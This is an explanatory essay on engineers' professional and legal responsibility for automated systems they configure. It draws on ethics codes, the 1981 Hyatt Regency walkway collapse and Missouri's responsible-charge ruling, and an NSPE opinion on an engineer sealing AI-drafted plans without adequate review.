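# Engineers' Professional Responsibility for the Automated Systems They Configure and Oversee

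## What professional responsibility is and why automation strains it

Professional responsibility is the set of duties that come with a professional role, beyond those of any citizen or employee. Engineers' main duty is to protect the people who use or live near what they build. Engineering societies began writing codes of ethics in the first half of the twentieth century, and most of the rules in those codes suit an engineer who works out a design, checks it and signs it. But engineers increasingly set up systems that then act on their own, such as controllers that run pumps and power lines, programs that write other programs, and vehicles that drive themselves. The engineer decides in advance what such a system may do, and is not always watching when it acts.

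Suppose an engineer at a water company sets up software to run a group of pumps overnight, when electricity is cheap. She enters the pressure limits, tests the software for a week and leaves it running. A month later she learns that one night it switched the pumps on and off so quickly that pressure surges burst a main, flooded a street and injured a resident. A vendor wrote the software, her manager approved the purchase, and an alarm sounded in a control room where the only operator was busy with other alarms. What is the engineer responsible for?

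### Kinds of responsibility

Part of the difficulty is that "responsibility" covers several different things, and she may have some of them without the others.

One kind of responsibility is the duty that comes with a role. In *Engineers, responsibility, and the public good*, Miles Budimir (2025), an editor who also teaches engineering ethics, compares engineers to parents. Everyone has a duty not to harm a child and to help her if she is in obvious need, but a parent must also feed, house and educate her. Budimir argues that engineers likewise take on obligations to the public that other people do not have. The philosopher Caroline Whitbeck distinguishes obligations that name an act from those that name an end. "Do not accept bribes" names an act, and anyone can follow it. "Engineers are responsible for the public safety" names an end, and Whitbeck holds in *Responsibility and Creativity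 in Engineering* that only someone with expert knowledge can work out how to reach it, usually by revising the plan as circumstances change. On that view, the water engineer still had a duty to the public after she switched the software on.

The engineer could not pass all of her responsibility to the control room either. Whitbeck borrows the philosopher John Ladd's idea of "official responsibility", meaning the duties a job description assigns. One person can transfer an official responsibility completely to another, but moral responsibilities cannot be transferred in this way. Watching the pumps at night was the operator's job, but the engineer still had reason to care whether anyone could do it.

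Moral blame concerns what has already happened. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and did so through a faulty action. Whitbeck also distinguishes forward-looking duty, which concerns what an engineer should bring about, from backward-looking blame, which judges what she did.

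Accountability is a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which may question, judge and possibly punish them. Cooper and colleagues take this definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Any such relation requires settling who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The water engineer's forum might be her manager, a licensing board or a public inquiry. She may have to appear before it even if she did nothing wrong, because organisations often choose the accountable person by their position or their ability to explain.

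Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of a harm, or the penalty for it. Cooper and colleagues distinguish liable people, who step forward to compensate, from accountable people, who step forward to answer. Under strict liability a victim need not show that anyone was at fault, so the water company might pay for every flooded house even if nobody at the company deserves blame. Conversely, the engineer might be badly at fault and pay nothing.

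These separations are sometimes sensible, but they have a drawback. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that accountability needs to match responsibility, by which he means actually contributing to the outcome. People have less incentive to take care when organisations punish them for things they could not reasonably have thought were theirs to prevent, or excuse them for things they could have prevented.

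### Control and knowledge

Most philosophical accounts of when blame is fair share at least three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023): the person had some control over the outcome, was able to know what might follow from her actions, and acted freely, without coercion. Automation most directly disturbs control and knowledge, though the third condition can matter a great deal to an employee under pressure from a manager.

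The first issue is control, which the engineer exercised a month beforehand, when she chose the limits within which the software operated. She was not at the pumps at three in the morning and could not have intervened, because she did not know that anything was wrong. The Stanford entry describes this as a general feature of automated decisions, in which designers settle ahead of time how the system will decide, rarely see the people it affects, and may influence outcomes years later. This distance makes the causal link less clear and can also weaken a person's sense that she is responsible.

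Knowledge is harder, because what a person ought to have known changes over time. The Stanford entry describes a programmer in the early days of the internet who released an experimental worm, a piece of code that copies itself from machine to machine. It multiplied much faster than he had expected. Worms were then almost unknown, and the entry discusses whether he was negligent if he truly could not foresee the result. Today nobody would accept that excuse. Philosophers also disagree about how much awareness blame requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes views ranging from requiring actual awareness that one's conduct is wrong to requiring only the capacity to become aware of it.

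Engineering has tended to expect a lot of its practitioners. Whitbeck describes how the profession, learning from accidents, kept adding to what a responsible engineer must consider: safety in intended use, then in likely accidents, in common misuse, under careless maintenance, and in combination with other equipment. As an example of the last, she describes a heart patient attached to an electrocardiograph plugged into one wall and a heart-pressure catheter plugged into the opposite one. When a janitor in the next room plugged in a vacuum cleaner with a near short, current flowed through the ground wire and the patient died. The death showed the need for a standard on isolating medical devices from one another's electrical grounds, and engineers who overlooked the problem afterwards could hardly claim it was unforeseen. Lawyers call this changing expectation the standard of care, the skill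 and diligence that a reasonably prudent engineer would use in similar circumstances.

Thompson similarly argues that failing to foresee a subordinate's particular lapse does not always excuse an executive, because some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. By that test, the water engineer can be responsible even if she did not predict the exact sequence of pump starts, because she should have known that controllers sometimes oscillate and that surges damage pipes.

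People disagree about whether the same test works for machines whose behaviour even experts cannot predict. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such machines open a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. The argument comes up again with the Uber crash in Tempe.

Automation can also take knowledge away from the people who are supposed to be watching. The Stanford entry gives two examples. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses over two years, contributing to three deaths. One operator testified that she had grown used to its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, so she failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose someone. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.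 Two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they assumed that its sophisticated Aegis system had information they lacked.

### What makes engineering a profession

Engineers' professional duties are stricter than an ordinary employee's because engineering is a profession. Whitbeck characterises a profession by its members' mastery of a specialised body of knowledge and their use of that knowledge to secure the well-being of others. Outsiders must therefore rely on the professional. Whitbeck remarks that she knows a surgeon should not leave instruments inside a patient, but that she would not know what to do even if she could guide the surgeon's hand. People who depend on engineers are in a weaker position than patients, who at least meet their doctors. Engineers generally never meet the people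 whose safety they are responsible for, and those people do not know the engineers' names.

Codes of ethics are the profession's written promise to those people. The best known in the United States is the *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body. Its first canon is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". NSPE compared the codes of other engineering societies and found that most treat this as the most fundamental obligation, though the wording varies. NSPE's code backs the canon with more detailed rules. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. She must accept personal responsibility for her professional activities, although she may seek indemnity for anything short of gross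 negligence. She may not sign a plan that others prepared outside her direction and control, a rule close to what North American licensing law calls responsible charge.

A joint task force of the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) drew up a separate code for software engineers in the 1990s. Under the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, software engineers accept "full responsibility for their own work" and approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests. They also take responsibility for detecting, correcting and reporting errors in the software they work on. This last duty fits the water engineer's situation better than any rule about signing, because it continues after release.

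The UK text is the most recent of the three and the only one to name artificial intelligence. In February 2026 the Engineering Council, which regulates the profession there, and the Royal Academy of Engineering reissued their joint statement, which dates from 2005. The *Statement of Ethical Principles for the engineering profession* (Engineering Council, 2026) keeps principles on honesty, responsibility to society, rigour and leadership, and adds a fifth on responsibility for the future of technology, society and the environment. As far as is reasonably practicable, engineers are to consider fully the risks of fast-moving technologies, "such as artificial intelligence and technologies with autonomous or semi-autonomous capabilities". They are also to anticipate misuse and manage a technology through to decommissioning. The Engineering Council (2026) said the new principle reflected the potentially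 transformative impact of technologies such as AI. The principle is broad but commits engineers only weakly. The statement cautions that "These are not rules or simple measures for decision making" and acknowledges that individual engineers cannot resolve some ethical issues alone. It would give little help to an engineer deciding whether a week was long enough to test a pump controller.

These codes differ in whom they cover. NSPE expects its members to follow its code, and a closing note adds that the code applies to real persons, whatever the form of the business they work in. A licensed engineer in the United States also answers to a state board, which has its own rules of conduct and can revoke the licence. Many engineers in American industry hold no licence, which state laws commonly permit. In the UK, registered engineers and technicians have committed to their own institution's code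 of conduct, which has the joint statement as its core, but people may call themselves engineers without registering. The software code has the widest stated scope, "anyone claiming to be or aspiring to be a software engineer", but the weakest enforcement, since a society can at most expel a member. ACM also has a general code, which it expects its nearly 100,000 members to follow, as reported in Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*.

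The programmer who wrote the pump software might not belong to a professional society or hold a licence or registration. Only the software engineering code of ethics would then apply to him, and nobody could discipline him under it. None of these codes covers the vendor as a company.

### Automation and the arrangements of oversight

Automation ordinarily means having a machine do a task that a person would otherwise do. Supervisory control is a common way of organising it. A person gives a computer targets and limits, the computer runs the equipment from moment to moment, and the person monitors it and steps in when necessary. The water engineer and the night operator shared the person's role. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, accounts or machines. The pump controller could do very little except start and stop pumps, but an agent with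 the goal "reduce the electricity bill" and a login to the company's systems might choose steps that nobody had listed. Orchestration means setting goals, permissions, division of work and checks for one or more automated systems without doing the work oneself.

NSPE's rules allow an engineer to take responsibility for coordinating an entire project and seal its documents, provided that the qualified engineer who prepared each technical segment has signed and sealed it. The coordinator can rely on the parts because a competent person has taken responsibility for each one. When agents produce the parts, nobody has done so unless the engineer orchestrating the agents checks their work well enough to take responsibility for it herself.

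Human oversight is the general name for arrangements by which people monitor an automated system and can correct, override or stop it. Engineers and lawyers usually distinguish three positions, according to where a person stands in relation to the loop in which a system senses, decides and acts:

- In the loop, a person must approve each action. A structural design program proposes a size for every beam, and none goes onto the drawings until an engineer has accepted it.
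- On the loop, a person watches and may intervene. A controller doses chlorine at a treatment works while an operator follows the readings and can take over by hand.
- Out of the loop, the system acts and no person approves or interrupts it. A protective relay trips the breaker on a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, using settings that an engineer chose months earlier.

An engineer is not negligent merely because she is out of the loop when a relay trips a breaker. No human could trip it fast enough, and an engineer who insisted on approving each trip would make the line more dangerous. Nearly all the care therefore has to come beforehand, in the settings and the tests. The engineer who sets the relay decides how it will respond without knowing which faults will occur.

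The labels can also mislead because they describe only the formal arrangement. The night operator at the water company was on the loop because he had an alarm and a stop button. But if the surges built up within seconds while he was dealing with something else, he was supervising in name only. An approval step can also provide little oversight if the approver sees two hundred requests an hour. Blame depends on whether the person had the information and the time to act differently.

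### Many hands and the barriers to accountability

Many people also contributed to the flooded street. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is difficult to assign moral responsibility to any of them. He rejected the two usual replies, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the whole group, because he thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they did so voluntarily.

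Thompson's later essay shows how to make that workable. Perhaps nobody caused an oil spill by any strict criterion, but it may still be possible to name people who failed to take the usual safety precautions while drilling. Likewise, when pumps fail and a street floods, it is better to ask who decided that the pumps needed no minimum interval between starts than to ask who flooded the street. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for choosing not to assign individual blame. Its members wrote instead that "information was not shared", which left reformers unable to tell whose role to redesign.

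He also admits that the method has a limit, because after a large disaster the faults of all the individuals may still add up to less than the harm. He therefore proposes naming particular people in advance to oversee how an organisation works, so that it is clear whom to blame if they neglect that duty. This adds more hands, with more exactly defined duties. The proposal lets an engineer apply the forward-looking sense of responsibility, though it depends on the overseer having enough power to change anything.

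Computing makes it harder to hold people accountable. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. In 2022 Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited these barriers for machine learning.

Many hands is the barrier closest to Thompson's, and it arises at several levels. No one person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate groups write separate modules, one system depends on others, and the fault may be in the hardware rather than the code. Machine learning adds another level, since developers often start from a model that another company trained and that is also the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through these levels as a hard but solvable technical problem, which is more hopeful than Thompson's "difficult even in principle".

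"Bugs" become a barrier to accountability when people treat software errors as a natural hazard. Software is then, in Nissenbaum's phrase, "a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". If errors are inevitable, no particular error looks like anyone's fault. As tools improve, errors once accepted as unavoidable can come to be seen as sloppy work, but statistical systems make more errors seem unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is right 94% of the time, as its developers promised. The developers can explain away any missed tumour as one of the expected errors, and if a patient objects that this does not excuse the error in her case, they can call it a bug.

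People make the computer a scapegoat when they say "the system did it" without asking which people were responsible. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helped cause the harm but intended nothing. Calling software intelligent or autonomous makes it easier to blame.

Ownership without liability is the industry's practice of claiming strong property rights in software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does, typically in licence terms. The water company may find that the vendor's contract excludes flood damage and that trade secrecy prevents it from inspecting the code. Cooper and colleagues, citing accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, add that manufacturers sometimes shift the blame to the human in the loop.

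They suggest audits at each stage of development, clearer standards of care, and strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Under strict liability, the residents would not have to prove anything about pump software. But strict liability would not by itself establish which of the water company's people should have acted differently. Thompson's objection applies here, since if only the organisation is held responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused.

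Four questions help in analyzing an accident: who had the authority to change or stop the system, who understood it well enough to see that it needed stopping, who had time to act, and who was sanctioned afterwards. The answer may be the same person each time, as traditional engineering practice assumes, or a different person for each question. The questions also apply to accidents in which no machine decided anything, such as the 1981 collapse of two hotel walkways in Kansas City, where a licensed engineer had sealed the structural drawings.

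## The Hyatt Regency collapse and the duty of responsible charge

On the evening of 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, about a year after the hotel opened. Between 1,500 and 2,000 people were there at the time. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory now known as NIST, investigated the cause at the mayor's request and reported 113 dead and 186 injured in its *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982). The Missouri Court of Appeals put the number of dead at 114 in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). A later case study, *Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways*, ranks the accident as the deadliest structural collapse in American history apart from terrorist attacks.

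An engineer could have found the fault behind the Hyatt Regency collapse with pencil and paper. Missouri's proceedings against the engineers produced a detailed account of a licensed engineer's responsibility for other people's work.

### One rod or two

Three walkways crossed the hotel's lobby, an atrium about 50 feet high, from the main tower to a wing with restaurants and a ballroom. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung separately to one side. Each walkway rested on three steel box beams, which the fabricator made by welding pairs of 8-inch channels together along their edges. Steel rods from the roof passed through both ends of each beam, and the beam sat on a nut and washer at each rod, so each walkway had six of these connections.

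The drawings the city approved showed a single rod running from the roof through the fourth-floor and second-floor beams. The builders used two rods instead. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other hung from the fourth-floor beam and held up the second-floor beam.

Let P be the load that one walkway and the people on it put on one connection. With a single rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam supports only the fourth-floor walkway, so it carries P. The second-floor walkway's load enters the rod lower down and travels up it to the roof without passing through the fourth-floor beam. With two rods, the lower rod pulls down on the fourth-floor beam with a force P, so the nut under that beam supports both walkways and carries 2P.

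The change can be compared to two climbers on a rope. If both grip the rope, each climber's hands hold one person. If the lower climber lets go and clings to the upper one's legs, the upper climber's hands hold both. The rope's anchor carries the same load either way, as did the hotel roof, which may be why the change looked harmless.

The National Bureau of Standards quantified this by weighing debris, testing replicas of the connection and estimating from a television crew's videotape how many people were on the walkways. The table gives forces in kips (1 kip = 1,000 pounds) for the most heavily loaded of the six fourth-floor connections.

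| Fourth-floor connection | One continuous rod | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Load the building code told engineers to design for | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Breaking strength expected under the code | about 35 | about 69 |
| Average breaking strength in the Bureau's tests | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Load at the time of the collapse | 9.9 | 21.4 |

The second row follows from the Bureau's finding that the load at collapse was only 31 percent of the strength expected of a connection that met the code. Codes require much more strength than the design load because materials and estimates vary. The original one-rod design also fell short, since 18.2 kips is less than even the design load of 20.3 kips. The Bureau estimated that this design had approximately 60 percent of the required strength. That is slightly more than 18.2 kips would give, though the Bureau's three tests on parts from the wreckage also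 gave results toward the top of its range.

With two rods, the walkways could barely support their own weight. Of the 21.4 kips on the worst connection, 18.9 came from the weight of the structure and only 2.5 from people. The Bureau thought there were at most about 63 people on the two walkways. In the original one-rod design, the 11.5 kips from the second-floor walkway would have bypassed the connection, leaving 9.9. The Bureau concluded that this design, although it violated the code, would have survived that evening. The third-floor walkway, whose connections carried only one walkway, stayed up, but according to the court record it had a "high probability" of failing at some point in the life of the building.

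The Bureau also checked other explanations and found that neither the materials nor the workmanship played a significant role. Witnesses had reported dancing on the walkways, so the investigators took the tempo from a recording of the music and calculated that dancing would have added little to the load. Separate replica tests in *Hyatt‐Regency Walkway Collapse* (1983) were broadly consistent with the Bureau's conclusions.

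### How nobody came to design the connection

G.C.E. had taken on all the structural engineering for the hotel. Its president, Jack Gillum, sealed the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, also a licensed engineer, ran the project under Gillum's supervision. Havens Steel Company made the steelwork.

A structural engineer's drawings show the overall design. The fabricator then prepares shop drawings, which show each piece in enough detail to cut, drill and weld it, and sends them to the engineer for approval. By custom, the engineer may leave the design of some connections to the fabricator, as long as the structural drawings make that clear. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals, Duncan testified that he had intended Havens to design the connection between rod and beam. But his drawing looked like a finished design. It left out load information Havens would have needed, did not show the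 special weld or the stiffening the connection required, and called for ordinary steel rods instead of high-strength ones. Havens reasonably assumed that the engineer had already designed the connection, so neither party did, although both walkways depended on it.

Havens then ran into fabrication difficulties and asked to use two rods. Duncan approved the request. One of the architects testified to asking Duncan whether the new arrangement was sound and being assured that it was. Duncan said he had done a calculation for shear, the tendency of the beam's thin vertical walls to tear, but the firm's files contained no record of it.

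Havens's shop drawings, dated January and February 1979, gave the engineers another opportunity to examine the connection, and G.C.E.'s procedures called for a detailed check of any connection like it. A G.C.E. technician compared sizes and materials with the design drawings and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the switch from one rod to two. Duncan replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". He did not sketch how the parts fitted together, and nobody calculated whether the connection met the code. The drawings went back to Havens stamped by the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect.

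The last opportunity came during construction, when the atrium roof collapsed. Poor workmanship caused the collapse, but while investigating it the engineers found mistakes in their own drawings for other parts of the atrium. The owner paid them an additional fee to check the whole atrium, and Gillum promised that "he would personally look at every connection in the hotel". The engineers checked only the roof steel, but wrote in their report, "we then checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory." The National Bureau of Standards read an October 1979 entry in the architect's daily log mentioning a report that fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by a team inspecting the atrium's connections.

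### The defence of relying on the fabricator

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in February 1984. A state commission heard evidence for 27 days and wrote a 442-page decision with 180 findings of fact, of which the engineers later disputed only five. In their defence, the engineers mainly argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, so Havens should answer for this one.

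Gillum also testified that he had no authority over Havens's employees and could not accept responsibility for a drawing he had no power to direct. This is a serious argument because control is one of the usual conditions for fair blame. An engineer might make a similar argument today about a vendor's software.

The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected the argument from custom because the custom conflicted with the state's licensing statute. Under that statute, an engineer who seals any plan for a project becomes responsible for the whole project, unless he attaches a signed and sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum had not attached one. The court held that a custom that contradicts a statute is void, and the legislature could change the rule if it wanted engineers to be able to rely on fabricators.

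The court also had a policy reason. Missouri exempted fabricators' employees from licensing, so if responsibility for the connection had passed to Havens, it might have passed to people whom the board could not discipline, some of whom might not have been engineers. The statute was meant to ensure that the public could always identify one licensed person responsible for the structure.

Gillum was right that he could not tell Havens's staff how to draw, but his firm could reject their shop drawings and had a contractual duty to review them. In a footnote, the court observed that the flaws in the original design might not have been critical if someone had reviewed the shop drawings properly. Gillum could have prevented the accident without controlling Havens's staff, by using the authority he had over their drawings.

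The commission also held Gillum responsible for Duncan's mistakes. He objected that courts in several states had refused to discipline estate agents for their employees' misconduct. The Missouri court answered that licensing exists to protect the public, not to punish, and that the engineering statute clearly places responsibility on the engineer who seals the drawings. Dennis Thompson would be uneasy about sanctioning someone for another person's fault. But Gillum was himself at fault, since he had sealed the critical drawing without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had.

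The commission found both engineers grossly negligent. It also found Duncan guilty of misconduct for assuring the architect that the two-rod design was safe without knowing whether it was. The board revoked Duncan's and Gillum's licences and the firm's certificate to practise. The appeal court reversed a finding of misconduct against Gillum over the atrium review, because the board's complaint had not included that charge, but it upheld all three revocations.

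The engineers had argued that one of their errors, the wrong grade of steel for the rods, did not matter because the rods had not broken. The court replied that it was judging a breach of duty. The engineers had breached their duty by the time the defective design went into the building with their approval, and the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen. In an ordinary claim for compensation, by contrast, the victim has to prove harm.

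### The seal, the standard of care and responsible charge

Missouri's statute uses the engineer's seal to show the public who is responsible for a project and to limit who may vouch for the work. An engineer commits a misdemeanour by sealing plans that neither he nor people under his immediate personal supervision prepared, even if the plans are perfect.

The standard of care determines how well an engineer must do the work, and courts ordinarily establish it through other engineers' testimony about normal practice. The Missouri Court of Appeals made this standard stricter in two ways. First, it said that the level of care required rises in direct proportion to the harm a design could do. An oversight that would be inadvertence on a garden shed could amount to indifference on a 35-ton walkway above a hotel lobby, particularly one that would fall if any single connection failed. Second, it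 said that common practice cannot excuse an engineer from following a statute or building code. The court thought expert evidence about acceptable practice was unnecessary in this case because the statute and the code had already settled the matter.

Under Missouri's statute, the board had to prove gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. The commission defined gross negligence as conduct showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". Courts elsewhere disagree on the term's meaning. Iowa and Wisconsin courts have treated it as an extreme degree of ordinary negligence, while Oregon courts, like Missouri's commission, have looked for signs of an indifferent state of mind. According to vLex's *Alternate Theories of Liability*, litigants in civil cases have cited the Missouri decision to argue that a seal by itself creates a duty above the usual standard of care. That would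 make the seal a basis for compensation, but the 1988 court was deciding only who could keep a licence.

Licensing law requires an engineer to be in responsible charge of work before sealing it. The usual definition, from the model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the organisation of state licensing boards, is "the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". The National Society of Professional Engineers quotes this definition in a position statement and expects the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or have supervisory direction and control over whoever makes them. An engineer who only reviews finished drawings, without involvement in the design, is not in responsible charge.

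California's definition is more detailed. The *Responsible Charge* section of the California Code of Regulations lists decisions that the engineer must make, or review and approve before anyone carries them out, when a project could endanger life, health, property or public welfare. They include which alternatives to compare, which design standards and materials to use, how to test, whether a fabrication method is acceptable, and how operators are to run and maintain the finished works. The engineer must also decide whether criteria or recommendations from someone else apply before adopting them.

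California also sets a test that a board can apply afterwards. The signing engineer must be able to answer questions from competent engineers in the same field in enough detail to leave little doubt that the signer understood the work, but does not have to win an argument about the design. Someone could have asked Duncan what load the nut under the fourth-floor beam carried, and the evidence suggests that he had never calculated it.

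Under the society's statement, an engineer who reviews only finished documents is not in responsible charge, while California accepts an engineer who reviews and approves other people's decisions. The difference is partly about timing. An engineer who approves the choice of a two-rod system before anybody draws it can still redirect the design, while one who receives a complete set of drawings can correct errors but may never learn which alternatives the designers rejected. California's rule leaves room for an engineer who comes in late and reviews every decision thoroughly, but the society's statement does not obviously do so. The same difference matters for engineers who seal work drafted by AI.

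California's definition of responsible charge excludes financial liability, so a company does not take charge of the engineering by agreeing to pay for any damage. It also excludes a manager's place in the hierarchy, except where the manager exercises independent engineering judgment, as well as accounting, labour relations, marketing and setting goals. A vice-president who only tells the design team to finish by March and save ten percent is therefore not in responsible charge. The same seems to be true of someone who gives an automated system a goal and decides nothing else.

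### Delegation inside and outside the firm

These rules still let an engineer delegate a great deal. In Missouri, unlicensed staff could do engineering work if a licensed engineer directed, continually supervised and checked it. Fabricators could choose simple connections from a published manual without using engineers, and the engineer could ask the fabricator's engineers to design harder ones. Duncan would have been allowed to do that if he had told Havens and supplied the loads, but he would still have had a duty to make sure the result was safe.

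States have also had to decide which people an engineer can supervise closely enough to be in responsible charge of their work. The construction lawyer A. Bradley Eben explains in *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed* that, until 2024, North Carolina's rules treated responsible charge as something an engineer exercised over employees. The old rule described supervision largely as running an office, and mentioned client contacts, financial control and staff training alongside the review of designs. California's definition of responsible charge excludes some of the same kinds of activity.

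An amendment that took effect on 1 May 2024 removed the word "employee", so that a licensed engineer can now be in responsible charge of work by subcontractors and other outsiders. In place of the employment relationship, the new rule sets conditions on how the engineer supervises. In the text that Justia publishes, the engineer must have "full professional knowledge of and control over the work" and must also:

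- have and use the authority to change, reject or approve the work, both while it is in progress and when it is finished;
- know its scope, needs, limitations and special requirements;
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show proficiency;
- accept full responsibility for it.

The engineer must also be able to prove all this, and must keep calculations, drawings and other records to do so. The board's lawyer, whom Eben quotes, warned that the change increased engineers' responsibilities, though it might look like extra flexibility, because hiring someone and supervising them poorly would no longer be enough.

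This seems an improvement on the old test, since Duncan was Gillum's employee and Gillum still did not check the drawing. The new conditions would also have made Gillum's duty regarding Havens clear. If he had no authority to change or reject its work, he should not have accepted responsibility for it, and if he had that authority, he had to use it. One weakness is that an engineer can keep thorough records of a superficial review.

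### What the duty presupposes

Duncan and Gillum had the authority to refuse the two-rod drawings, the training to see what was wrong with them and more than two years to act. They also lost their licences. Responsible charge works well when the same people have the authority, understanding and time to act, and face sanctions if they fail to. Whether all of these conditions hold depends partly on the kind of work they are doing.

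Responsible charge is easier for a building because its design is bounded. Everything important about the connection could fit on a few sheets of paper and be checked against a building code, and the connection would not change on its own after the engineer approved it. When the design did change, Duncan received a request and then a drawing, and Havens waited for his approval both times. Missouri could reasonably make one seal cover every document because a building project produces a finite number of them. A pump controller that chooses new actions every night gives an engineer nothing comparable to approve in advance. The engineer could still be in responsible charge of its limits, tests and operating procedures, which California's list is broad enough to include, although most software work falls outside licensing law.

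The duty also assumes that an engineer can check work with much less effort than it took to produce. The National Bureau of Standards needed laboratory tests to learn that the connection would fail at about 18 kips, but anyone who drew the two-rod arrangement and asked what was holding up the lower walkway could have seen that the load on the connection had doubled. Where checking takes as long as doing the work, a reviewer must either repeat it or trust it. Requiring the engineer to take part from the beginning helps, because she already knows why the designers made their main choices, but following every choice also takes time.

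Finally, responsible charge depends on being able to ask people what they did. Duncan thought Havens had designed the connection and Havens thought Duncan had, so either could have uncovered the mistake by asking the other. An engineer who has delegated decisions can meet California's test only by learning the reasons from whoever made them. Good subordinates also raise doubts their supervisor has not thought of, as G.C.E.'s technician did when he asked Duncan about the second rod.

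## When an engineer seals work drafted by AI

Engineers now delegate drafting to software as well as to people. The National Society of Professional Engineers' Board of Ethical Review publishes advisory opinions on cases that identify people by letter instead of by name. Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, considers whether an engineer stayed in responsible charge of two documents that AI tools had drafted, one of which the engineer checked much more carefully than the other. The opinion does not bind licensing boards.

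### One report and one set of plans

Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer with several years of experience, had two jobs for Client W. One was a report on an organic contaminant of emerging concern, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site that A had been observing for over a year. The other was a set of plans and specifications for modifying the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. A had strong technical skills but was less confident as a writer, and had relied on a mentor, Engineer B, to review drafts until B's recent retirement.

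A used AI for both jobs. For the report, A entered the client's information into an open-source program and got a first draft after a few refining prompts. A then checked the key facts against journal articles, searched to make sure the wording did not match anyone else's, and rephrased some passages. A marked the report as a draft, sealed it and sent it to the client without mentioning the software.

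For the plans, A used a drafting tool that was new to the market and A had never tried. The tool produced basic layouts and technical specifications. A looked them over briefly, adjusted some elements to suit the site, and again did not mention the software.

Client W was satisfied with the report but remarked that it read as if two different authors had written it. The introduction was very polished, while the groundwater analysis needed small edits for grammar and clarity. The plans were much worse. Some dimensions did not line up, and they lacked key safety features that local regulations required. The client found these errors and told A to revise the plans.

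### What the Board concluded

The Board found A's use of AI for the report partly ethical and partly unethical. A knew the subject and had reviewed the draft thoroughly, so the report had remained under A's direction and control. The Board did not consider it deceptive in itself to use AI to help with writing. But A had uploaded the client's private information without permission, which the Board considered equivalent to placing it in the public domain. The report also lacked citations to the relevant technical authorities.

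In discussing privacy, the Board seems to treat "open-source" as if it meant "public". An engineer can run an open-source program on her own computer without disclosing anything, while a proprietary program may send everything she types to a vendor. The risk to privacy depends on who receives the information and what they may do with it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), an advisory from British Columbia's regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, describes the risk more exactly: a third party may control the system, gain access to confidential material and use it to train a model that other people also use.

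On the plans, the Board held that using the drafting tool was not unethical in itself, but that A erred by not maintaining responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the documents. The Board treated this as a breach of licensing law, and therefore of the society's code, which requires engineers to obey their state's registration laws. It added that technical work from an AI tool needs at least as much scrutiny as work from a person. The stated facts mention a seal only on the report, but the Board's conclusion assumes that A sealed the plans too.

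Third, the Board concluded that A had no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it. The regulators disagree most on this point.

### Computer drafting and the design CD-ROM

One of two earlier cases about computers that the Board relied on was Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*. In that case, one engineer had sealed documents he prepared with a computer-aided drafting and design system, and another had sealed documents that people under his direction had prepared with such a system. The Board found both engineers' conduct ethical, but warned that an engineer who trusted a system that had served him well before might be tempted to adopt a solution he neither prepared nor fully understood. The Board already expected artificial intelligence to follow.

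Case 90-6 also revised an older ruling, Case 86-2. The 2024 opinion does not discuss Case 86-2, although the facts of that case are closer to the supervision of AI. The chief engineer of a large firm had sealed plans by other engineers, some of them unlicensed. He helped set the concept and the design requirements and answered technical questions, but the firm had too many projects for him to check each design in detail, so he relied on his confidence in the people he had hired. The Board first ruled this unethical, reading "direction and control" so literally that he would have had to do all the work himself. Many engineers objected that this did not match normal practice. In Case 90-6 the Board decided that he could have sealed the plans if he had checked and reviewed them "in some detail".

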